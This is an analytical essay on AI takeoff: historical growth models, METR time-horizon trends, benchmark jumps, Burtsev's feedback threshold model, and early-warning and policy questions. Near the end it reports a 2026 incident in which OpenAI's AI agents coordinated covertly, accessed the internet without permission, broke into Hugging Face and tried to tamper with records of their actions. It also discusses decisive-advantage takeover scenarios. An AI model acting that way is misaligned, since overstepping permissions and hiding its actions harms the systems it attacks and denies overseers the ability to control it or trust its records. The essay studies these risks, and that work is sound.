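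In his reply to Garfinkel, Christiano agreed that the figures for AD 1 to 1500 were unreliable and showed how much the evidence for accelerating growth depends on them. If output grew fivefold between AD 1 and 1700, and had grown at the same rate from 10,000 BC to AD 1, it would have increased about 13,000-fold in that earlier period. Nobody thinks it grew that much, so growth must have accelerated. But if output only doubled between AD 1 and 1500, the same calculation gives about a hundredfold increase, which is plausible without acceleration. If the estimate for AD 1 is wrong by a factor of two or three, there could therefore be no evidence of acceleration.

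Christiano still favoured continuous acceleration. Growth clearly sped up after 1500, when the data are better, and he thought a model with three exponentials fitted that period terribly. A model with more parameters should also fit better by chance. Hanson reported an average error of 1.7% for his preferred model and 10% for a hyperbola, but his model has eight parameters and a hyperbola has two or three.

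Garfinkel answered that a transition lasting a few centuries would also produce accelerating growth after 1500. He pointed out that nomadic foragers can't accumulate much equipment, that farming societies depended on plants and animals for energy, and that industrial societies have fossil fuels and organised science. Christiano objected that a long list of differences makes a sudden change less likely, unless something made them all arise together. Garfinkel thought the changes could have triggered one another. In one account he cites, trade raised English wages, which, along with cheap coal, made labour-saving machines worthwhile, and the machines led to further innovation.

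Archaeologists can estimate past populations independently of the old guesses by counting radiocarbon-dated remains. These counts often show isolated bursts of growth in particular regions, which Garfinkel considered mild evidence against a steady hyperbola. Christiano distrusted the counts because people who change how they live also change what they leave behind. He found a break more plausible at the start of farming than at the start of industry, because the supply of farmed food can grow quickly while the supply of wild food stays roughly fixed. The two ended the exchange closer than their preferred models suggest. Garfinkel thought a noisy hyperbola and a one-off transition were about equally plausible, and Christiano's conclusion from history about another acceleration was "maybe, maybe not".

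### How much a few transitions can support

Even with perfect data, there would be very few cases. Hanson's preferred model contains only two speed-ups in economic growth, and he added a third by treating the growth of animal brains, which doubled in size about every 34 million years, as the phase before foraging. The three speed-ups are similar in size, which is why his forecast looks precise.

The precision depends heavily on that third case. If we treat the speed-ups as random draws from one bell curve on a logarithmic scale, all three give a 90% prediction interval for the next doubling time of about five days to a month, while the two economic cases alone give about 21 hours to six months. But brain size is not a measure of output, as Hanson acknowledged, so it is hard to say why its growth should be evidence of how much faster an economy can grow.

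The forecast depends as much on the choice of formula. Hanson also fitted a simple sum of four exponentials, whose average error of 1.8% was barely worse than that of his preferred model. This version splits the change from farming to industry into two smaller speed-ups, of about 15-fold and 4-fold. If the next speed-up were like either of those, output would double every one to four years rather than every week or two.

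Choosing which events to count can also make history appear to accelerate. Roodman describes a 1947 work in which the writer François Meyer marked the upswings of human history at 4500 BC, 550 BC, AD 1100 and 1750. Each gap is about 40% as long as the one before. Extending the pattern gives another upswing around 2010 and infinitely many by about 2180. But only the first and last of Meyer's dates correspond to Hanson's transitions, and people who know more about recent history than earlier periods will naturally find more recent turning points. Experts on evolution also have difficulty deciding which events to count. Szathmáry counted seven major transitions in 2015, one fewer than in his book with Maynard Smith.

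Hanson's list is also limited because he chose events by whether growth sped up. He notes that fire, writing and computers did not start new growth phases. A forecaster asking whether AI will start one should count those cases too, which makes new phases look like a rare result of important inventions. Studying continents separately might have added cases, but Roodman found the early records for Africa and the Americas too short or uncertain to model.

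Yudkowsky and Hanson disagreed from the start about which transitions belonged on the list. Hanson thought the arrivals of humans, farming and industry were comparable because growth rose suddenly each time. Yudkowsky said that farming set too low a standard, and that only the dawn of life was comparable to an AI that improves itself, and only in size. Each chose events by the feature his own theory treats as important, so neither list is independent evidence for that theory.

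Davidson's report for Coefficient Giving, *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, includes a weaker argument that avoids choosing between them, which he calls an ignorance perspective. On this view, growth has sped up greatly in the past for reasons nobody fully understands, so people should assign some probability to it happening again. This is a good reason not to assume that growth will stay near 3% a year, but it applies equally to a sudden acceleration and a gradual one.

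## Whether measured AI progress has jumped

AI progress has a much shorter record than economic growth, but it is better measured. The record includes two systems from the 2010s that people often describe as sudden leaps, and several steep rises since 2025.

### AlexNet and AlphaGo

AlexNet, the neural network that won the ImageNet contest in 2012, got all five of its guesses wrong on 16.4% of images. The winners in 2010 and 2011 had done so on 28.2% and 25.8%. At that pace, AlexNet's improvement would have taken nearly four years instead of one. Grace does not count this jump of about three years as robust.

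The change in the rate of progress that followed was larger. The winning error rate fell to 11.7% in 2013, 6.7% in 2014 and 3.6% in 2015, a cut of about 40% a year, compared with less than 9% between 2010 and 2011.

AlphaGo, a program by the AI company DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, in March 2016. Many experts had expected such a win to take about another ten years. DeepMind rated the best earlier programs at about 1,900 Elo points and the version of AlphaGo that beat the European champion in October 2015 at about 3,100. That gain of 1,200 points equals 12 years of progress if Go programs had been gaining 100 points a year, or six years if they had been gaining 200. Extra hardware explains a small part of the gain, since a version running on a single machine was rated at about 2,900.

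AlphaGo is a good candidate for a substantial jump, though only in one game. DeepMind put far more money and computing power into Go than earlier programmers had, which fits Christiano's view that jumps happen where few people have been trying hard.

### Time horizons since March 2025

In March 2025 the best AI systems had a time horizon of about an hour. Kinniment and colleagues report that public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. METR originally estimated a doubling time of seven months. The table compares some of METR's readings with what the seven-month trend would have given.

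| Date | Reading | Seven-month trend | Lead over trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 1 hour | 1 hour | – |
| August 2025 (GPT-5) | 2.3 hours | 1.6 hours | 3 months |
| November 2025 (Claude Opus 4.5) | about 5 hours | 2.2 hours | 8 months |
| February 2026 (Claude Opus 4.6) | about 12 hours | 3.0 hours | 14 months |
| November 2026 (best public models) | up to 27 hours | 7.2 hours | 13 months |

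Going from one hour to 27 takes about 4.75 doublings, or 33 months at seven months per doubling. Only 20 months have passed, so the 27-hour reading came about 13 months early. A 13-month lead is far below AI Impacts' ten-year standard for a substantial jump, which would require the time horizon to grow about 145,000-fold at once. The lead also built up over several models, which is what we would expect if the rate of progress had changed.

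The biggest step in the table, from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, is also one of the least certain. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, notes that the two models came out only two and a half months apart, which would make the step a jump of about six months. But METR's 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. At 5.3 hours, Opus 4.6 would have improved on Opus 4.5 by slightly less than the old rate implied, while at 66 hours the jump would have been nearly two years. METR had too few long tasks to narrow the interval, and later warned that readings above 16 hours were unreliable on that task set.

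The last row uses a different set of tasks, so it isn't directly comparable with the rows above it. If the time horizon had doubled every 3.6 months since March 2025, it would now be about 47 hours. The published figures therefore don't all fit a single trend, and the apparent pause after February 2026 may be due to the new tasks or to an overestimate for Opus 4.6.

METR had already changed its tasks once, in January 2026. METR (2026) did not retest the oldest models on the new tasks, and when old and new estimates were combined, the doubling time was still 196 days. But *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about that update, put recent growth at about tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months, compared with threefold a year before 2024, so the current pace was already visible in early 2026. The post predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, but METR's latest estimate does not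 yet show a slowdown.

The growth rate is more reliable than the time horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for errors in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, while a plausible systematic error changed the time horizons by a factor of 2.3. An error that multiplies every time horizon by the same factor doesn't affect the doubling time, but an error that grows with task length would. This could happen if METR's human testers were more skilled on the harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check.

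The same proportional increase in time horizon can also reflect different gains in ability. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, and found that tasks that take people two minutes were nearly as hard for AI as tasks that take them 30. Raising the time horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. This could exaggerate progress while the best systems were crossing the two-to-30-minute range, but they had passed it by March 2025, so it does not explain the growth since then.

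Two forecasts from early 2026 are a fairer test of whether progress has been surprising than a curve fitted afterwards. In January, Cotra predicted a time horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 60% chance that it would be between 15 and 40 hours. By March she thought this forecast was much too conservative, but the November measurement, made on different tasks, is close to it. In February, *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) fitted S-curves to METR's data and predicted that progress would plateau soon, which has not happened.

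### Steep rises on individual benchmarks

Scores on several benchmarks have risen much more steeply than the time horizon. The last column of the table shows how much the odds of success grew. A 50% success rate is odds of one to one, and an 80% success rate is odds of four to one.

| Benchmark | First result | Later result | Months | Growth in odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3 | under 1% | 79% | 8 | over 370-fold |
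| FrontierMath Tier 4 | about 5% | 97.6% | 14 | about 770-fold |
| Remote Labor Index | 2.5% | 41.3% | 13 | 27-fold |

A bounded score can rise steeply while ability improves at a constant pace. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain et al., 2025) models a score as 1/(1 + e^(−*α*(*C* − *D*))), where *C* is the system's ability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and *α* is larger when the questions are closer together in difficulty. If *C* rises at a constant rate, the odds of success grow exponentially and the score follows an S-curve. On such a curve, the FrontierMath score would have been 5%, 22%, 59%, 89% and 98% at intervals of three and a half months. It would have gained 37 points in the second interval and nine in the last, even though ability rose by the same amount in each.

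FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of very hard mathematics problems run by Epoch AI. According to the news outlet QbitAI (September 2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on it, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated. Each answer is right or wrong, but the average over dozens of problems can still rise smoothly. Epoch AI revised the problems between an earlier result and this one, so the two scores are not exactly comparable. The usual S-shaped curve of benchmark scores could account for most of the rise, and two scores cannot show whether there was a jump between them.

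The jump in scores on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles whose rules the player must discover, is harder to explain away. When the benchmark launched in March 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation reported that people could solve every puzzle and that leading AI models scored under 1%. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 79% on the standard setup by November. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on that setup and 100% on one adapted to OpenAI's models, so the change of setup alone added about 30 points. Even on the standard setup, the odds of success implied by the top score doubled roughly every month.

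The rise from a near-zero score may reflect a real jump in the ability to learn unfamiliar rules, or it may reflect preparation, because developers could train models for this kind of puzzle once they had seen it. The starting score isn't enough to tell which, since it doesn't measure how close the earlier models were to solving the puzzles.

The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a professional. Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, when the best agent scored 2.5%. According to Anthropic's November 2026 figures, Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%, and Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra each scored about 21%. A single flaw can fail a whole project, so agents probably made some earlier progress that these scores didn't show.

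Fable 5.2 was only about three months ahead of trend, although the gap between it and Opus 5.5 looks like a jump. It reached 41.3%, up from 21% for Opus 5.5 about six weeks earlier. In the year before Opus 5.5, the odds had been doubling about every three and a half months, and at that rate the same increase would have taken nearly five months.

In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported an even sharper change. GPT-6 Astra broke into the institute's hardest simulated company network in every run it completed, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had never succeeded. Such an attack depends on a long series of steps, so a small gain in reliability per step may account for much of the change. Astra also had extra starting access because of a setup error, and nobody was defending the network. The number of steps each model completed would be a better test for a jump in skill, although a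 company under attack would care more about whether the attack succeeded.

### Combined indices and tests for a break

The Epoch Capabilities Index is less affected by saturation than any single benchmark. To develop its method, Ho and colleagues fitted a formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The best models' estimated ability rose roughly in a straight line over time, even though the method doesn't use release dates.

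They then looked for a change in the growth rate by fitting two connected straight lines, placing the join where the lines fit the data best. Growth was 0.35 units a year before April 2024 and 0.69 afterwards, an acceleration of 1.95 times, just short of the twofold threshold they had set. When they ran the same test on simulated data with no acceleration, it falsely detected one 38% of the time on average, so the test alone is weak evidence.

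Other evidence supports a change of rate in 2024. Epoch AI compared several curves by how well each predicted data not used to fit it, and found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures. It also found a 40% acceleration in METR's time horizons, dated to October 2024. In both analyses, Epoch AI links the change to reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI found that after the first of these came out in September 2024, the best score rose by a steady 14 points a year, compared with six for other models.

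AI progress may have accelerated again in 2026. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Fable 5.2 scored 174 on the index in November, above the earlier trend for reasoning models. Extending that trend by 14 points a year from earlier record scores gives 167 to 169, so Fable 5.2 was about four to six months ahead. Mantell and Stewart (2026), also in *The Epoch Brief*, report that its predecessor, Fable 5.1, scored 166 in October. But Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a new statistical method for the index from 4 November, which could account for part of the difference.

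### A jump or a steeper slope at Anthropic

The best evidence for a recent change of rate comes from one company, Anthropic. METR's staff spent eleven weeks there in 2026 examining how fast its models, including some unreleased ones, were improving. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises METR's main result, which is that scores on Anthropic's version of the capabilities index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

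METR's estimate depends on which models and methods it used. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 across analyses and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. METR tentatively guesses that AI's help with research accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, which would make the acceleration partly a product of the feedback loop.

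The same data could also contain a jump. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, grants that the public models alone could fit a single jump when Anthropic introduced its Mythos models, with the same rate of progress before and after, but argues that the unreleased models rule this out. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, replotted METR's data and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before also fits well.

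These explanations can fit the past year equally well and still lead to different forecasts. Suppose an index had been rising by 15 points a year and then rose by 30. That could be a one-off jump of 15 points on top of the old rate, or the rate could have doubled. The index would rise by 15 points the following year if the jump was a one-off, and by 30 if the rate had doubled. Readings from unreleased models help distinguish them because they fill the gaps between public releases. However, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot repeat the full analysis.

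### Work that is harder to score

Nearly all of these measures use tasks with clear answers. For the takeoff dispute, it matters whether the acceleration extends to work that requires judgement, such as choosing which experiment to run.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) compared 20 models with human experts on eight open-ended AI research problems. Each model designed experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate AI agent wrote and ran the code. The models' efficiency, measured by how much computing time they needed to match an expert's result, had been doubling every 14 months, but since December 2025 it has doubled every three months. The quality of their final results, however long they took, doubled every 14.6 months throughout.

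The two measures can diverge because research usually has diminishing returns. Suppose each doubling of computing time adds one point to a result. A model that starts one point ahead of an expert will reach the expert's final score in half the time, and a model that starts two points ahead will reach it in a quarter of the time. A modest gain in quality then produces a large gain in speed. The same experiments can therefore support opposite answers about whether progress has accelerated, though this does not explain why the speed measure changed in December 2025.

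METR's November update also included tasks that require judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI ability, and its staff considered none of the tests useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results show that models are less capable at such tasks, but without earlier results for comparison, they don't show how fast that ability is changing.

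*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark-based projections with data on real work inside AI companies. At an 80% success rate, the projected time horizons were 33 times as long as those OpenAI observed and 41 times as long as Google's. A constant gap would mean only that real work is harder than benchmark tasks. But Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal time horizon grew much more slowly than the projections between June and October 2026, which is better evidence that the acceleration on benchmarks does not fully carry over to real work. However, four months is a short period, and the projections were extrapolations, not METR's measurements.

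### The claim that no inflection had appeared

In *Humanity in the Age of AI* (November 2025), El Louadi argued against Yudkowsky and Soares that AI's record contained "no phase transition, no inflection point" and no sign of self-accelerating improvement. His main chart shows AI models' loss from 2012 to 2025 as a smooth line. But he predicted the loss from growth in training computation using a scaling law, rather than measuring it. Both inputs were smooth, so the line would have been smooth regardless of what AI systems could do.

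He also argued that returns were diminishing, because the yearly gain on the MMLU exam fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025 while research spending rose. But gains on any bounded test shrink near the top. Under Ho and colleagues' formula, rising from 90% to 94% takes as much improvement as rising from 50% to about 64%.

If "inflection" means a change of rate, the claim was probably already wrong when El Louadi made it, since the acceleration that Epoch AI found began in 2024. The 2026 data make it even harder to defend. His narrower claim, that no AI system had sustained its own improvement without people, has held up better. METR found that AI was probably speeding up Anthropic's researchers, which is evidence of a stronger feedback loop but not of one that runs without people.

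## How much warning a threshold would give

Fermi's team could predict when their pile would become critical because they understood how the neutron count should rise as it approached that point. AI researchers have no equivalent measurement. Burtsev, of the London Institute for Mathematical Sciences, has built a model of AI research in which the threshold could easily be crossed without anyone noticing.

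### Burtsev's reproduction number

The model has a reproduction number, *R*, like that of an epidemic, which depends on three quantities. The gain, *a*, is how much a small improvement in AI's research ability would raise the productivity of later research if nothing got in the way. Only a share of this gain, *χ*, survives testing, training and deployment and reaches the next generation of systems. The hardening rate, *σ*, is how quickly further progress gets harder as ability rises. The formula is

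*R* = *χa*/*σ*

Suppose one more point of ability could raise research productivity by 10%, half of that gain reaches the next generation, and each point makes further progress 4% harder. *R* is then 0.5 × 10/4, or 1.25. The effects of a small improvement grow from one development cycle to the next when *R* is above one and fade when it is below one.

None of these quantities is a level of ability, so the threshold need not coincide with human-level AI or any other milestone. Two companies with equally capable models could be on opposite sides of the threshold if one is better at turning AI's ideas into working systems. The loop can also be above the threshold while people still take part, if they check and use AI's work efficiently.

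The formula for *R* doesn't include the speed of research either. In Burtsev's basic model, more money or computing power speeds up progress without changing *R*, so rapid progress is poor evidence that the loop has crossed the threshold.

A loop just above the threshold would look ordinary for a long time. With Burtsev's starting research speed and half-year development cycle, and *R* at 1.1, the effect of a small extra improvement would take about 87 years to double. If research were ten times as fast, doubling would take 12 years. However fast research became, the doubling time could not fall below about 3.6 years unless the development cycle also got shorter.

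After rising above one, *R* can fall back below it, because progress gets harder as AI nears the limit of a particular approach. A scientific breakthrough could raise that limit and restart the process.

Companies also learn from each other. Suppose each of three companies has an *R* of 0.5 from its own improvements and gains another 0.3 from each rival's. Each company alone is well below the threshold, but their combined *R* is 1.1. A company that measured only its own loop would miss this.

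Burtsev illustrates the model with five scenarios that differ only in the gain. All five use a scale of ability with today's AI at 0, human-level AI at 0.5, superintelligence at 0.8, and the limit of the current approach at 1.

| Scenario | Gain | Highest *R* | Years to human-level AI | Years from there to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 0 | 0 | 24 | 72 |
| Smooth scaling | 0.5 | 0.18 | 21 | 53 |
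| Weakly supercritical | 3 | 1.06 | 13 | 12 |
| Transient takeoff | 6 | 2.1 | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| Rapid transition | 15 | 5.3 | 4.5 | 0.45 |

In the third scenario, *R* starts at 0.75, rises just above one when AI is about 11% of the way to the limit, and drops back below one at about 30%. The period from human-level AI to superintelligence comes entirely after that, yet it lasts 12 years instead of 72. AI still multiplies the productivity of research when *R* is below one, so feedback can shorten a takeoff sixfold even then, and it would be a mistake to watch only for the crossing.

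Burtsev assumed the inputs behind these figures. He chose the 24 years to match surveys in which experts expected human-level AI around 2050, and the half-year cycle because it seemed plausible. Nobody has measured the gain or the rate at which AI research gets harder, so he picked values that would produce different kinds of outcome. The scenarios show how much the results depend on the strength of feedback, but not which row resembles the real world.

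### What a finite record can settle

More data would help only up to a point. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord shows that no measurements over a limited range of ability can confirm or rule out singular growth unless the forecaster assumes a formula for growth beyond that range. Suppose the speed of progress has been proportional to *A*² at every measured level of ability, *A*. If this continues, the formula gives infinite ability at a finite date, but if the speed becomes proportional to *A* instead, growth becomes exponential. The existing measurements fit both possibilities. Growth that has looked exponential so far could also become singular later.

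Ord counts increasing returns as some evidence for an intelligence explosion, but measurements of AI ability are too rough to tell which side of the threshold a close case is on.

A short record of the time horizon can easily mislead. The blog post *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* calculated that if the time horizon doubled every month after Anthropic announced its Mythos Preview model, it would exceed 11,000 hours, or more than five years of full-time work, by the end of 2026. The post called this unlikely, and in November Kinniment and colleagues reported only 27 hours. Anyone who had taken the steepest recent growth as the start of an explosion would have raised a false alarm.

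The opposite mistake is also possible. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* points out that explosive growth close to the threshold may take many decades to show in economic output.

Well above the threshold, the signal would be clear but there would be less time to act on it. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) consider a case in which AI does all AI research and nothing else holds progress back. They use estimates of the returns ratio from three fields of AI research. The central values are between 1.2 and 1.9, though the ranges for two of the fields extend below one. On their average figures, the pace of progress would take more than nine months to double and about 17 months to rise tenfold. A government that waited for the pace to double would have less than eight months before it reached ten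 times the original.

### Signs that might help

Sarma and colleagues say forecasters lack real-time indicators that would give early warning of rapid gains in AI ability. Generation time is one candidate, because it limits how fast even a strong loop can grow. Ord wants companies to report it separately for a model's main training and for the reinforcement learning that follows. A falling generation time would be a reason to prepare for faster change, but it wouldn't show whether the loop had crossed the threshold.

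The strength of the loop depends on how much AI speeds up research, which is harder to measure. In a 2026 piece for METR, two researchers who co-wrote *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* call this the most uncertain relationship in their model. They cannot rule out a rapid and extended acceleration, and they say AI companies could release much more of the relevant data.

Companies have begun to publish some of this information. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports the share of the company's AI research done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Anthropic estimates that the share of research and development work AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% to 26% between March and August 2026, a figure Chan, Winter and colleagues cite. Even so, the remaining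 human tasks may still hold back the whole process.

People who agree on how much AI helps individual researchers can still disagree about how much it speeds up overall progress. Anthropic estimated that its staff would need roughly ten times the fourfold productivity gain they report for overall progress to double in speed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes this and guesses that making researchers work about five times as fast would be enough. If the staff's reports are accurate, the doubling is close by Redwood's estimate but far off by Anthropic's.

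*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 measures that could narrow such disagreements. They include trials that compare people working with and without AI, records of how researchers spend their time, and the share of research spending that goes to computing power rather than staff. No single measure would be reliable, but comparing them might reveal errors. For example, if researchers said AI had made them much faster, their time records ought to show it.

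Outsiders may not see the evidence in time, though. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that an Anthropic risk report relied substantially on non-public evidence, including internal monitoring for signs of acceleration. Even people with access may not get a clear answer. When METR assessed Anthropic's progress from inside the company, much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organizations were unsure how to combine it.

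Some systems also show a threshold is near by recovering from small disturbances more and more slowly as they approach a tipping point. In the lake equation, a system leaves its lower state when the outside cause, *c*, passes 0.385. A small disturbance to that state halves in 0.35 units of time when *c* is 0, in 1.5 units when *c* is 0.357, and in about 9 when *c* is 0.384. Someone who repeatedly disturbed the system and timed its recovery could notice that it was near the threshold without knowing where the threshold was.

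Burtsev's equations have the same property. A disturbance might be a company's sudden gain from a rival's leaked method, and the test would be to measure how long the advantage lasted. The table assumes a six-month development cycle and research about twelve times as fast as in Burtsev's starting case.

| *R* | Time for the effect to halve |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 years |
| 0.9 | 10 years |
| 0.99 | about 100 years |

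The effect is large but probably too slow to be useful. Fermi's pile settled within minutes, so his team could repeat the test many times. In AI research, hardware, staff and methods would all change before anyone could tell whether an advantage took two years or ten to halve.

This sign would not help with every threshold. An aeroplane's range produced no feedback as it approached the width of the Atlantic. To predict a payoff threshold, forecasters have to know what the missing requirement is and measure progress towards it directly.

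### The case for acting early

In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that people should act before a threshold is visible. They compare the problem to bacteria that double every hour in a dish. If the colony becomes visible when it covers a thousandth of the dish, it will have been growing for a day or more, but it will cover the whole dish in only ten more hours.

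Their case for danger doesn't depend on thresholds. They write, "Takeoff speed doesn't affect the outcome." They think AI that keeps getting better at predicting and steering the world will eventually surpass people and kill them, whether quickly or slowly. So someone who thinks a slow takeoff would be safe disagrees with them about more than thresholds.

Gradualists such as Christiano expect weaker systems to arrive first, and these could reveal problems while people can still correct them. Chan, Winter and colleagues describe a 2026 incident at OpenAI in which developers learned of such problems from systems far short of superintelligence. The company had assigned about 1,200 AI agents to work separately on tests of hacking ability. The agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission, broke into the AI company Hugging Face and tried to tamper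 with the records of what they had done.

But such lessons are useful only if developers have time to apply them before the next system arrives. Ord warns that AI-driven research could make each new model a larger step, leaving fewer intermediate systems to learn from. Suppose a capability measure grows fourfold a year and companies release a model every six months, so each release doubles it. If progress became eight times as fast and the interval stayed the same, each release would multiply the measure by 256. If change is very gradual, people may instead get used to each step and never treat any of them as the moment to act.

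Early restrictions could also delay medical treatments and other benefits, and Chan, Winter and colleagues warn that a government might use badly designed rules to slow every company except one it favoured. They propose preparing measures in advance and activating them as evidence emerges. Reporting rules, emergency plans and ways to pause particular research projects would fit this approach. If a law takes two years to pass and an intelligence explosion would leave only eight months after becoming visible, waiting for clear evidence would make the law too late. That possibility supports inexpensive preparation even if a threshold is unlikely, but a long halt to AI development would need a stronger case.

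### A decisive lead in a gradual takeoff

People who expect a gradual takeoff often assume that no single company or country will get far ahead. Kokotajlo (2019) challenged this assumption in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*. A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough that the leader could take over the world, whether or not it tries.

Kokotajlo started from Christiano's expectation that AI would resemble the Industrial Revolution but run 10 to 100 times as fast. He argued that a country 30 years ahead of the rest during the industrial era could have conquered the world, and that at the faster pace a lead of between about four months and three years would be enough. A company could gain that lead without inventing more than the rest of the world combined, because it could use others' published ideas while keeping its own secret. He thought there was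 at least a 30% chance that one project would gain such an advantage.

He later wrote in his *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* that the argument was wrong because he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. Suppose a company has 300 ideas that its rival lacks, and the rival finds 100 a year, so the company is three years ahead. If research everywhere becomes ten times as fast, the rival can find 300 ideas in less than four months. The lead needed for a decisive advantage may also have shrunk, from 30 years to three, but the company still has only a tenth of the lead it needs.

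A company could stay ahead of its rivals by the same amount of time if most of its progress came from its own secret work. Kokotajlo guessed that a company doing 30% of the strategically important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably still gain a decisive advantage. It might then take over a government through lobbying and activism rather than war.

Secrecy at an AI company would also reduce the warning everyone else gets, because public measures could continue to rise smoothly while the company's unreleased systems moved far ahead. Kokotajlo's more recent proposals address this problem. According to Lawfare, *AI 2040*, a plan he wrote with others, has the United States and China delay superintelligence and be extremely open with each other about AI research.

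### Thresholds that companies choose

AI companies use "threshold" in another sense in their safety frameworks, which set out how they will manage severe risks. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, developers use these frameworks to specify in advance which abilities would pose an intolerable risk without sufficient safeguards. One example is the ability to help people with basic technical backgrounds create and deploy chemical, biological or nuclear weapons.

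A line of this kind marks the point at which a company has decided to act, and a model can reach it without any abrupt change. An AI research loop could also cross Burtsev's threshold without any model reaching a line in a company's framework, because *R* does not depend on a level of ability.

Companies also have to allow for the time it takes to prepare safeguards. Suppose a company draws a line at a certain time horizon and needs six months to prepare. If time horizons double every seven months, it must start when its models are at about 55% of that level. If they double every 3.6 months, it must start at about 32%. A company that planned for the slower rate but faced the faster one would have only about three months. Measurement errors add to the problem, so the company needs a wide margin even if there is no natural threshold near the line.

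Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed that companies adopt "common limits" based partly on their models' loss after the main training. Each company would promise not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomes shared measures but notes that this loss does not reflect later reinforcement learning. A model could therefore become much better at research without approaching the limit. Chan, Winter and colleagues suggest that governments also consider limiting how much AI abilities can increase in a given period. Such a limit would apply to a sudden acceleration wherever it began, if someone measured the right abilities often enough.
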